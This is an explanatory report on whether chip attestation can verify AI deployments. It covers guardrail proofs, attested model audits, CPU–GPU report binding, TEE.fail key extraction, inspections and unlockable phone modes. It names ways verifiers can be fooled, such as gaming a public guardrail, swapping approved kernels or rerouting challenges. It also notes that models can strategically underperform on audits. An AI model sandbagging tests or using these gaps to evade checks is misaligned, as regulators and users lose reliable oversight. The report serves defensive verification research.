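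Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that all of the 2011 certificates had expired by 24 October 2026. Machines without the replacements still started but were missing fixes to the start-up process. A week later, WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026) still gave instructions for checking which certificates a machine had. Neither article described widespread computer failures. A public count of the machines with the new certificates is hard to find, and the lack of visible failures isn't much evidence of how many were updated, because a machine that missed the update looks normal to its user.

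Measured boot can distinguish the two because the new certificates change the hash of the allowed list. But a verifier that accepted only the old hash would reject every updated machine, so verifiers had to accept both hashes during the changeover.

### What withdrawal costs

A PC that fails to start inconveniences one person, but an AI cluster can fail as a whole because, as the Trusted Computing Group notes, a machine with hundreds of racks needs almost every component working. Suppose a manufacturer withdraws a firmware release that 5,000 GPUs are running. If the verifier applies the change at once, all 5,000 fail attestation in the same hour, even though none is broken. A grace period avoids this, but during that period the hospital's records would be on GPUs running firmware with a known flaw, which would probably be public by then.

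Owners whose machines fail to start are also tempted to turn secure boot off. Microsoft advises against doing this to work around the expired certificates, because it entirely removes secure boot's protection against malicious start-up software. A withdrawal that stops many machines from starting could therefore leave some of them less secure than they were with the flaw.

A burned fuse also permanently prevents operators from downgrading, which they may want to do if a new release is slower or doesn't work with their software. AMD's separate commit step reduces this risk by letting operators test a release first. Shen and Qin point out that tying keys to the exact firmware contents, as DICE does, would make it harder for tampered firmware to get a valid key. But new firmware could then no longer sign as an older version, and several releases could no longer share one version number.

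All of this leaves owners dependent on the vendor's servers. TechSpot's *Windows PCs with outdated certificates will stop receiving security updates* (2026) reports that the certificates behind Windows Update also expire and must be replaced periodically. According to WindowsForum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026), supported machines that get their updates directly from Microsoft need certain patches by 17 May or 19 June 2027, or they may lose access to Windows Update. A computer in storage during those months could then be unable to download the update it needs.

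AMD's certificates come from a single worldwide internet service, described in IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*. The service creates each certificate on request and may refuse identical requests that arrive within ten seconds of each other. To reduce dependence on it, AMD lets customers download certificates in advance and store them. According to AMD, this works even for firmware versions that don't exist yet, although its specification also lists an error for version numbers above the latest. The certificates last seven years, so a data centre with a stored set could keep checking reports through a long outage, but it couldn't learn what AMD had revoked in the meantime.

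## Can a chip's report show that an AI model's safeguards were running?

Suppose the operator also offers the hospital an AI assistant, and promises that a filter checks every answer before a doctor reads it. The GPU's report can't confirm this, because it identifies the firmware and the mode but not the AI model, the filter or any other program that uses the GPU.

The main processor sends the GPU small programs called kernels, and the GPU's standard software doesn't verify that they are the intended ones either (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *WarpGuard*). The filter could also run outside this GPU, on the main processor or another company's server.

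The confidential virtual machine's own report can cover the filter if the filter is part of the software image that the machine started from. The hospital then needs both reports and a way to tell that they come from the same machine. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, describes a single verification result for an Intel-based virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in Azure. It is meant for customers who want to know that the parts are cryptographically bound together before releasing any secrets.

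### Linking a program to an answer

A start-up hash shows that the filter was loaded, but not that a particular answer went through it. Software can add that link:

1. The TEE hashes a public program f as it loads, which gives the measurement m.
2. The program takes a question x and any secret input s, and produces an answer r = f(x, s).
3. It calculates d = Hash(x, r) and asks the TEE for a report that includes d.
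4. The TEE signs m and d together.
5. The hospital checks the signature, compares m with the hash of the published program, and recalculates d from its own copies of the question and answer.

If the operator alters the answer on its way to the hospital, d no longer matches. If the operator removes the filter from the program, m no longer matches.

The TEE signs whatever value of d the program supplies, so d alone doesn't show that the answer was filtered. The hospital can rely on d only because anyone can read the code of f and confirm that it filters the answer before hashing it. A program that hashed an unfiltered answer would have a different m.

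### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents, which are systems that can plan and use tools. A guardrail is software that checks what goes into and comes out of an agent. Developers often want to keep their agents private, while users want evidence that the advertised guardrail ran. In this design, the guardrail is open source and part of the measured program f. The private agent is the secret input s, which f loads after being measured, and everything the agent receives or sends must pass through f.

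The design was tested with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEE. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran elsewhere, and the enclave reached it over the internet through an API, an interface to another company's service, so the experiment did not attest any accelerator.

The safety guardrail had the same gap. It used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard also ran behind an outside API, so the report covered the code that called it but not the model itself. The enclave can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the user has to trust that service to run the model it advertises. A second guardrail, Loki, picked out factual claims in an answer and checked them by searching the web.

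To test the verification, Jin and colleagues altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. This is good evidence that they built the system correctly, but none of these trials tested whether harmful content could get past an intact guardrail.

Running inside the TEE made each step 25–38% slower:

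| Step | Outside the TEE | Inside the TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the answer, safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the answer, factual test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing a report added about 98 ms, and checking one took about 5 ms. The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, which matches the two safety rows, but all four rows average 30%. The times varied a lot from one question to the next, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. A user waiting several seconds for a chatbot would probably tolerate any of these slowdowns.

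The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. An ordinary server that could run the same agent cost $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. The first was 18.5 times as expensive mainly because the enclave has to keep the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. Neither price includes charges for the outside models, so a busy service's total bill would rise by a much smaller factor.

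### A filter can run and still fail

Llama Guard 3 was not very accurate on the test messages. When it flagged a message as unsafe, it was right 59% of the time (its precision), and it caught 54% of the messages that really were unsafe (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

For every 100 unsafe messages, a filter like this would catch 54 and miss 46, and it would also flag about 38 safe ones. All 46 missed messages could come with a valid report, because the filter did run. Loki caught 81% of the false answers but also rejected 39% of the true ones.

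A malicious developer could cause more harm than these averages suggest. The guardrail has to be public so that users can check its hash, so the developer can practise against a copy until something harmful gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice. The private agent is another weak point, because f loads it after the TEE has taken the measurement. An agent that could run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts and contain no executable code.

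In their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advised against it and attached a report. This version also left out part of the link, because d covered the answer but not the question. A dishonest developer could therefore obtain an attested "yes" to a harmless question and present it as the reply to a risky one. The agent supplied reports only when a user asked for one or when it judged the question important, so users had no evidence about its other answers.

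Hashing the question may not be enough if other software edits it first. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a record for AI systems that help to score grant applications. It would cover the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template, and both the original application and a cleaned version. Software makes the cleaned version, which the model reads, by stripping out hidden text that an applicant could use to give the model instructions. With hashes of both versions, an auditor can detect whether the agency also removed something that mattered. Bicakci says the record certifies the process, not the quality of the decision.

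### PAL\*M adds the GPU

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, attested a model together with the accelerator it ran on. They used a confidential virtual machine built on Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and an H100 in confidential computing mode. A request names an operation, such as training a model, testing it or answering a prompt. Software in the virtual machine carries out the operation and puts four things in the machine's report:

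operation, challenge, hashes of the inputs, hashes of the outputs

A timestamp or a nonce serves as the challenge. If the operation uses the GPU, the measurements include the GPU's attestation. The report also includes the hash of the virtual machine's image, so a verifier can check the software that did the measuring. The encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU ties their later traffic to the attested GPU.

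The measurements for a single answer cover the prompt, the model, the tokenizer (which converts text into tokens), the answer and the GPU. The hospital could therefore check that the promised model produced the answer, without receiving a copy of the model.

The framework defines ten kinds of proof, but none is for a safeguard. The nearest substitute is a chain of reports. One could show that the developer fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a particular dataset, and another that the resulting model wrote the answer. If the dataset consisted of refusals of dangerous requests, the chain would prove that the model had received this training, but not that it would refuse the next such request. Chantasantitam and colleagues say developers can add new kinds of proof by writing more measuring scripts. A proof for a filter should therefore be possible, but the researchers didn't build one.

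Hashing a training dataset is harder than hashing a program. The data may be too large for protected memory, so it stays on a disk that the operator controls, and training reads the records in random order. An ordinary hash would differ with each order. PAL\*M instead turns each record and its position into a number, and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime q:

dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × h(record 3, 3) × … (mod q)

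If q = 23 and three records hash to 5, 7 and 3, the product is 105 and the remainder is 13, regardless of order. If the operator substitutes a third record that hashes to 4, the remainder becomes 2. Including the position prevents the operator from passing off one record as another without changing the result. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, and it works only when training reads every record exactly once.

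The extra time depends mostly on how much other work there is:

| Operation | Without measurement | With measurement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, data on disk | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge, data on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| A chat of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
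| A single-prompt proof with Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The paper gives 66% for the last row because it divides the extra time by the new total rather than by the original time. Hashing the 15 GB model accounts for nearly all of the increase and takes about as long for one prompt as for fifty. A service that kept the model in protected memory could presumably hash it once for many customers. The original times already include the slowdown from running in a TEE.

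A customer has to trust Intel's processor, NVIDIA's GPU and the measuring software. The threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing or power use. The team used Tamarin, a program that searches for possible attacks, to confirm that a model of the protocol meets its security goals. But the model treats the virtual machine and the GPU as a single trusted unit, so it doesn't test an attempt to swap the GPU.

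An operator might also run the same prompt several times and show the hospital only the best answer. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier issue short-lived nonces or demand a proof of the whole conversation. Either measure would make this harder, but the operator could still try more than once before a nonce expires.

### Attestable Audits

A regulator may care less about individual answers than about whether the model in use is the one that passed a safety test. The developer won't want to give the model to an auditor, and the auditor won't want to reveal the test questions in case the developer trains the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both parties send their secrets to a TEE:

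1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair and includes the public key in its report.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this report. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a report that includes hashes of the model and the test.
4. When the developer later offers the model to customers, a fresh TEE retrieves the logged report and refuses to continue if the model's hash is different.
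5. Each customer gets an answer with a report that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

This would also catch an honest mistake, such as deploying the wrong version. Unlike Jin and colleagues' system, though, it requires a new audit whenever the model changes.

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. They compared it with the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU:

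| Measure | Enclave, compressed model | GPU, full model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correct answers | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

These prices make the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper states 21.7 times, but that figure matches its price for running the model on a main processor without an enclave ($2.61). Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with confidential computing might reduce the overhead to a factor of five, and later results are better. In PAL\*M's test of an uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, the measurements added about 13% to the time. Asad and Grunseid found little slowdown from confidential computing itself on one GPU with tuned software. Cost is no longer a strong argument against attested audits of models this small.

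Compression weakens the conclusion more. If the full model doesn't fit in the TEE used for the audit, the developer can have a compressed copy audited and then deploy the original. Another report proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. Their toxicity rates were close in this test, but compression might change the effect of a developer's filter or refusal training more. Other research cited by Schnabl and colleagues found that models can also strategically underperform on tests, in which case a valid report would certify a misleading score.

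Everyone has to trust Amazon, which supplies both the TEE and the key that signs its reports. The parties could repeat the audit on several vendors' hardware and let each regulator choose which report to trust. But the model and the test questions would then be on every vendor's system, and a flaw in any one system could leak both. The published protocols also omit protection against replayed reports, and a real service would need that protection.

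### Changes after loading

All three systems identify programs by the code that was loaded. *WarpGuard*, whose authors mostly work at NVIDIA, concerns attacks that happen after the code is loaded. Earlier research had shown that a crafted input can overflow a GPU program's memory and make the program run its own instructions in an unintended order. The code stays the same, so its hash still matches.

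An attacker can also swap one approved kernel for another. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe a robot whose obstacle detector is replaced by a different legitimate model that nearly always reports a clear path. Both models have approved hashes, so a verifier could detect the swap only with a record of which one was supposed to run at that moment. An attacker who could redirect the hospital's assistant to an old but approved filter would cause the same problem. WarpGuard records which kernels the main program starts and the paths they follow, then compares these with a map of permitted behaviour. It detected the attacks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Nobody has yet shown that such detailed tracing would be practical on a data-centre GPU.

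IFP, a US think tank, wants future chips to attest directly to a model's safeguards, such as its safety training. It proposes a three-year, $30 million (approximate) research programme to build a mature prototype of this and other checks. IFP argues that developers currently can't make verifiable claims about safeguards without giving others full access to the model. The software prototypes show that this is too strong, since a TEE can hash a private model or run a public filter around a private agent. But none of the three experiments ran a separate safeguard on an attested GPU. A developer could try this by adding a filter to PAL\*M's virtual machine, running both the filter and the model on the H100, and including the filter's hash in each report. This looks like an engineering task, although attestation wouldn't make the filter more accurate.

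| System | What it measures | What it leaves out | What a relying party may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU report alone | Firmware, settings and mode | The AI model, the filter and the program in use | A genuine GPU was in a known state |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The guardrail's code and the answer, and the question if the developer includes it | The private agent, the outside models and any GPU | The published guardrail code handled this answer |
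| PAL\*M | The operation, its inputs and outputs, the virtual machine and the GPU | Any separate safeguard, and whether the data or test was any good | This model produced this answer or test result on attested hardware |
| Attestable Audits | The model, the test, the score, the prompt and the answer | Behaviour that the test didn't cover, and any GPU in the prototype | The model that answered, or a compressed copy of it, got this score on this test |

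## What has to be true for a report to be believed?

A verifier can confirm that a signature is valid, but the signature doesn't show that the signed statement is true. For example, PAL\*M gives the hospital good evidence of which model answered, but only if the processor and GPU it relies on report accurately. That depends on five assumptions, and different people could break each one.

| Assumption | Who could break it | What would help |
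|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer is honest and guards its keys | The manufacturer, a thief, or a government that compels it | Open designs, outside testing, several makers |
| The measured firmware has no exploitable flaw | Anyone who finds a flaw before the maker fixes it | Minimum versions, reports that list fixes |
| Nobody has extracted a signing key from the hardware | Anyone with physical access to the machine | Physical protection, seals, inspections |
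| The GPU report belongs to the machine doing the work | The operator, who carries the messages | Joint CPU and GPU reports, a parts list for each machine |
| The reference values mean what the verifier thinks | Whoever publishes them, or a careless verifier | Published source code that outsiders can rebuild |

### When the owner is the adversary

Cloud confidential computing mostly protects a customer from software and from the people who administer it. According to Asad and colleagues, a customer using AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't have to trust the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines), the cloud company's administrators or the other customers. The customer does have to trust AMD, and also whoever houses the running hardware, because an invasive physical attack can break the protection. In most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also houses the hardware, so the customer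 still has to trust that company's technicians not to open the machine and attack the chip.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats the data centre as a disinterested party because it assumes that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. Large providers also have guards, cameras and biometric locks to keep strangers away from the machines.

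A governance rule reverses these incentives. Suppose a regulator caps the size of training runs, and an AI developer owns its data centre. The developer has a motive to cheat and employs the people who guard the chips. It also wouldn't lose customers by attacking its own chips. A report from the same GPU could therefore be good enough for the hospital but give the regulator very little assurance.

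### Trust in the manufacturer

According to Asad and colleagues, trusting AMD means trusting that it has not built a backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys secure, and issues authentic certificates. They describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

A government could pressure that one company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the example of US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The post suggests that such a letter could force a chip maker to disclose the signing keys of individual processors, but describes this as speculative because it assumes that makers keep those keys. National security letters usually cover customer records, so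 a government would probably need a different legal power to get a signing key.

Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the most serious threat from a state. A backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging would be in every chip of a production run, whereas an attacker who opens chips in a laboratory has to repeat the work for each one.

Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to check their proposed guarantee processor for backdoors. A chip maker could put the processor in separate blocks on the chip and publish the design of only those blocks. A published design doesn't prove that the factory built it, so a laboratory would also have to cut open sample chips and compare them with the design.

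Using several suppliers helps the regulator more than the hospital. If independent operators run the same job on different makers' hardware, a single honest operator can expose a false result. But every operator also receives the data, so the hospital's records could leak from more places.

### Flaws in approved code

A flaw in the firmware that signs reports can undermine every other check, as Shen and Qin showed when they recovered a root seed from an AMD processor. Once the maker has fixed a flaw, the verifier can require a minimum version that includes the fix, as AMD's customers can for its microcode flaw, but no minimum version can exclude a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about.

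A report can also leave out some of the code that runs. When a confidential virtual machine starts, its kernel runs small programs from tables that the host supplies to describe the hardware. According to the Ritual employee's post, researchers have shown that a malicious host can use these tables to reach the virtual machine's protected memory. Intel's TDX can measure the tables if the operator configures it correctly, but the post reports that Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for them. Without those reference values, every value the hospital can check might match while the operator's code runs inside the protected area.

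### Physical access to a signing key

In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that academic research called TEE.fail had shown that an attacker with physical access to a server could obtain attestation keys and give false assurances about GPUs. Georgia Tech's short notice of the research, *TEE.fail*, describes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as protecting data even from attackers who fully control a system's software. The chip makers responded that they had never promised protection from attackers who control the hardware.

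AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that the company planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research did not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. After two related attacks, Intel had advised relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

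The vendors' position is consistent, since both had published these limits before the attacks. It also works for a hospital that uses a well-guarded cloud. But the vendors say their technology is not designed to stop the adversary the regulator is worried about.

AMD has since become somewhat more flexible. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes a different attack that requires physical access and might let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD still places this attack outside its threat model, but released fixes for several generations of EPYC processors anyway. According to Asad and colleagues, current AMD firmware also checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up, and the attestation report shows whether the check finished. Neither change reverses AMD's reply to TEE.fail.

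Intel (2026) describes an optional mode that detects altered memory. The processor stores a short check value with each small block of data and recalculates it when reading the block back. Intel's paper gives the length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. At 28 bits, a random guess would pass about once in

2²⁸ ≈ 268 million

attempts. The check values take up space that servers normally use to correct memory errors, so the mode makes the memory somewhat less reliable. It also detects only changes, so it doesn't stop an attacker from reading the encrypted data.

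Others have tried to add evidence of who holds the hardware. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestation identifies a genuine platform but gives no details of its surroundings. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes a protocol that combines the chip maker's root of trust with one from the data centre operator. Intel has announced a similar mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor to its factory state gives it a new identifier, which invalidates the old statement. Operators don't have to take part, and the tools had not been released when the Ritual employee wrote about it.

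An endorsement like this would help the hospital rule out a processor in an unknown person's laboratory, but for the regulator it would only confirm that the developer being checked has the processor. It would be more useful to the regulator if an independent company controlled the building and the developer's staff couldn't reach the servers alone.

### Linking the CPU and GPU reports

The operator carries messages between the hospital and the GPU, so it could answer the hospital's challenge with a healthy GPU and send the work to another one. To prevent this, the hospital can tie both processors' reports to one session:

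1. The hospital sends a nonce to its confidential virtual machine.
2. Software in the virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU, checks the GPU's certificates and requests a report that contains the nonce.
3. The software creates a key pair and calculates d = Hash(nonce, GPU report, public key).
4. The main processor signs a report that contains d and the measurement of the virtual machine.
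5. The hospital checks both reports, recalculates d, and uses the public key to encrypt the patient records.

The measurement identifies the software that ran the second step. If anyone can read that software and confirm that it sends work only through the attested session, the operator can't substitute another GPU later, because the substitute would lack the session keys. NVIDIA's arrangement of one GPU per virtual machine suits this method.

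The combined report is only as reliable as its weaker signature. If somebody has extracted the main processor's attestation key, the hospital can't trust the combined report even if the GPU is sound, because it relies on the main processor's report to know which software was using the GPU.

### Google's method for machines with many roots of trust

A server can contain many other parts that load their own firmware, such as network cards. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes how the company checks them together. For each machine, Google signs a policy that lists every root of trust inside it. Each entry includes the part's unique identity, expected firmware, the expected measurement of each start-up stage, and the root certificate used to validate its reports.

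Before a machine receives any work, a verifier does the following:

1. It reads the policy, which Google stores on the machine itself.
2. It checks the policy's signature and makes sure that Google hasn't revoked it.
3. It sends a nonce to every root of trust. A management controller passes these requests on and collects the signed replies.
4. It compares each part's identity, firmware and measurements with the policy.
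5. If everything matches, the machine receives user data and a short-lived credential that lets its jobs use other services.

The policy can be kept on the machine being checked because the machine can't forge Google's signature, and each policy has a serial number that Google can revoke to prevent the reuse of an old one. The verifier keeps its own copies of the public keys and the revocation list, so it doesn't need a central database to be available each time it schedules a job.

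If a check fails, Google sends the machine no customer work and automatically tries to reinstall its software. Most failures come from faulty software updates, and Google automatically stops an update when failures start to rise. A regulator should also expect most failures to come from faulty updates, and shouldn't treat every failed report as evidence of cheating.

A replacement GPU fails the policy check even if it is genuine and healthy, because its identity isn't on the list. After a repair, Google updates its record of the machine and issues a new policy. But Google owns the machines and writes the policies, so a regulator would need somebody independent of the owner to sign the policies and confirm each change of parts. A dishonest owner might also forward a challenge to a listed part that was now in another machine. The session between the virtual machine and the GPU would address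 this for GPUs, but Google's document doesn't describe an equivalent link among all the other parts.

Ansari discusses a method for finding a chip's approximate location. A trusted server sends a challenge and times the reply, which can't travel faster than light:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip replies to a server within one millisecond, it is within about 150 kilometres of that server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. This method could help show that a chip hadn't left a country, but not which of two neighbouring machines it was installed in. It also relies on the signing key still being inside the chip.

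### What a matching value proves

Reference values can be wrong without anyone cheating. Hopper GPUs have a repair feature that permanently turns off faulty memory channels by burning fuses. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and NVIDIA warns that some older drivers don't recognise the change as legitimate. A repaired GPU can therefore fail attestation even though it works normally.

A match can also prove less than the customer assumes. Google signs the measurements of the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines and publishes the binary, but according to the Ritual employee's post, it doesn't publish the source code. Customers can confirm that they got the binary Google intended, but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. On Azure, Intel's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system. The customer's own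 system appears in a separate record that this layer manages. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get the same hash as the running copy.

The usual remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, and therefore the same hash. A regulator could then pay a laboratory to examine the source and know that the results applied to the measured program. This wouldn't make the program safe. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", because it identifies the program without showing how it behaves.

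### Seals and inspections

A regulator who doesn't trust the owner needs evidence that the owner can't produce alone. A tamper-evident enclosure can supply this by making it hard to reach the chip without leaving a mark. A simpler version is a numbered seal across the server's case, which an inspector photographs at installation and checks against the photo at each visit. Neither stops the owner from opening the machine, so they are useful only if someone inspects them.

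Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If they choose n chips at random and the owner has tampered with a fraction f of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300. If the owner has tampered with 100 chips, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, but the chance falls to 26% if only 10 were tampered with. This assumes they recognise tampering whenever they see it.

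A single stolen attestation key can be enough to cheat unless the verifier requires a separate report from each chip on a register, under that chip's own identity. With that requirement, the owner would need a stolen key for every chip it wanted to misreport, and random inspections are good at finding tampering on that scale. Ansari describes proposals for registers that would track chips from manufacture to destruction, and rates them "near-term".

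Inspections need no new technology, but they require a lot of labour and show the state of a site only on the day of the visit. Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring. The framework itself describes its highest levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

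### How much tamper resistance is enough?

Ansari argues that whether a chip is "tamper-proof" depends on who is attacking it, and describes three tiers of adversary:

| Adversary | Realistic attacks | What the defence has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Mostly through software, such as changing weakly protected firmware or disguising workloads | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
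| Well-resourced groups that are not states | Physical attacks on selected chips, with tools they can buy | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| States | Laboratory attacks on individual chips, and compromised supply chains | Leave evidence that others can find later |

The boundary between the first two tiers looks less secure after TEE.fail. University researchers did that work, and a company that owns thousands of AI chips could presumably hire people with similar skills. Ansari notes that the H100's existing protections were built for cloud customers and don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

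Ansari recommends making tampering by states detectable rather than trying to make it impossible. This follows the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. No known enclosure can reliably stop a national laboratory with unlimited time, so a treaty that required one might never take effect. If tampering leaves traces, other countries can find it through inspections, by cutting chips open or by comparing registers.

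The reasoning resembles ordinary deterrence. An owner who weighs costs and benefits will comply if

cost of the attack + (chance of detection × penalty) > gain from cheating

Suppose an unreported training run would earn a company $50 million, the attack on the chip would cost $5 million and the fine would be $200 million. Any chance of detection above 22.5% would then make cheating unprofitable on average, even though the chip is far from tamper-proof.

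This argument fails against an owner who no longer minds being caught. A government that openly leaves a treaty can break the seals in front of the inspectors and keep using the chips. Petrie and Aarne would rely on their chip-destroying enclosure in that case, but they doubt it could stop a national intelligence agency. The comparison with nuclear inspections is also weaker here, because the owner of a working AI cluster may be able to misuse it without building anything more, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

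Ansari's standard is still reasonable for a treaty that mainly needs to show whether its members have kept their promises. Early proof of a violation gives the other members time to respond, as long as inspections are frequent compared with the length of a training run. The standard is not enough for a limit that has to hold after an owner decides to break it.

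## How do modes that an owner can unlock work?

An owner-unlockable mode gives the owner a permitted way to do what otherwise takes an attack. Phones and laptops have had such modes for years, and a well-designed one has four steps:

1. The owner shows that they have authority over the device, for example by pressing a button on it or entering a password.
2. The device erases the data that its protections were guarding.
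3. It records the change of state in a place that the owner's new software can't alter.
4. The owner can lock the device again by a documented procedure.

The first step stops malware from unlocking a device by itself, and the second stops a thief from unlocking a stolen phone to read its contents. The record lets a buyer or a remote service learn of the change, and the last step lets someone return the device to ordinary use after an experiment. Enrolling a Machine Owner Key or taking ownership of an OpenTitan chip changes who approves the software, whereas unlocking can remove the need for approval.

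### Android phones

Most Android phones come with a locked bootloader, which starts only an operating system signed with a key that the phone trusts. Manufacturers decide whether a model supports unlocking. Where they allow it, Android Open Source Project's *Lock and unlock the bootloader* recommends this procedure:

1. The owner opens the developer settings and turns on an option called "OEM unlocking".
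2. They restart the phone into its bootloader and send an unlock command from a connected computer.
3. The phone displays a warning, and the owner confirms with the phone's buttons.
4. The phone erases the user's data and clears what is left in its working memory.
5. Only then does the phone store a flag that marks the bootloader as unlocked. The flag survives restarts.

A thief who can't get past the lock screen can't reach the setting in the first step. Malware on the connected computer could send the command, but it couldn't press the buttons. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow*, the confirmation screen starts with "do not unlock" selected, and the command fails if nobody responds within 30 seconds.

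The phone erases the owner's data before it stores the flag. If it stored the flag first, a thief could cut the power before the erasure and then start their own software with the owner's photos still in storage.

After unlocking, the owner can install any operating system, even an unsigned one. The code that starts the bootloader has a separate lock. The guidance says that opening this lock should require pressing a physical button, and that software running on the phone should not be able to change the code while it is locked.

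Locking the phone again erases the data a second time. The Android Open Source Project's *Device state* gives the example of someone who buys a used development phone. If the buyer locks the phone and it then starts without a warning, they can be confident it runs the manufacturer's software.

An unlocked phone doesn't verify its operating system, so an attacker could replace the one the owner installed. Some phones, including Google's Pixels, address this by letting the owner enrol a verification key. On the Pixel 2, the owner unlocks the phone, stores their public key in a special partition and locks the phone again. The phone then accepts an operating system signed with either the manufacturer's key or the owner's. The guidance says that only the end user should be able to set this key, not the factory or anyone who handles the phone before it reaches the user. This restriction presumably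 makes it harder for a reseller to deliver phones that already trust the reseller's software.

### What an unlocked phone reports

Android gives each result of the start-up check a colour. For remote parties, it has a matching set of values that the phone's secure hardware can include in a signed certificate:

| Colour | Situation | State in the certificate | Key field in the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
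| Green | Locked, with the manufacturer's key | Verified | Hash of the manufacturer's key |
| Yellow | Locked, with the owner's key | SelfSigned | Hash of the owner's key |
| Orange | Unlocked | Unverified | 32 bytes of zeros |
| Red | The phone failed verification | Failed | No guarantee about its contents |

A yellow or orange phone shows a warning for ten seconds at every start. The warning includes the first eight hexadecimal digits of the verification key's hash, which is 32 bits. An attacker would therefore need about

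2³² ≈ 4.3 billion

attempts to find a different key with the same eight digits. This is within reach of a determined attacker, but the certificate contains the whole hash, which is far harder to match.

Suppose the hospital has a phone app for reading patient records and doesn't want it to work on unlocked phones. Its server sends a nonce, and the app has the phone's secure hardware create a key pair. The hardware returns a certificate for the new key that includes the nonce and the boot state. The server can accept green phones and reject orange ones. It could also accept yellow phones with a particular owner's key, for instance if the hospital's engineers maintain a version of Android.

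The owner of an unlocked phone controls its operating system, so the server has to distinguish the parts of the certificate that depend on that system from the parts that don't. Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* describes two lists in the certificate. The secure hardware generates or collects the "hardware-enforced" list without relying on Android, while Android itself supplies the "software-enforced" list. The software-enforced list is reliable only if the phone is locked and its state is Verified.

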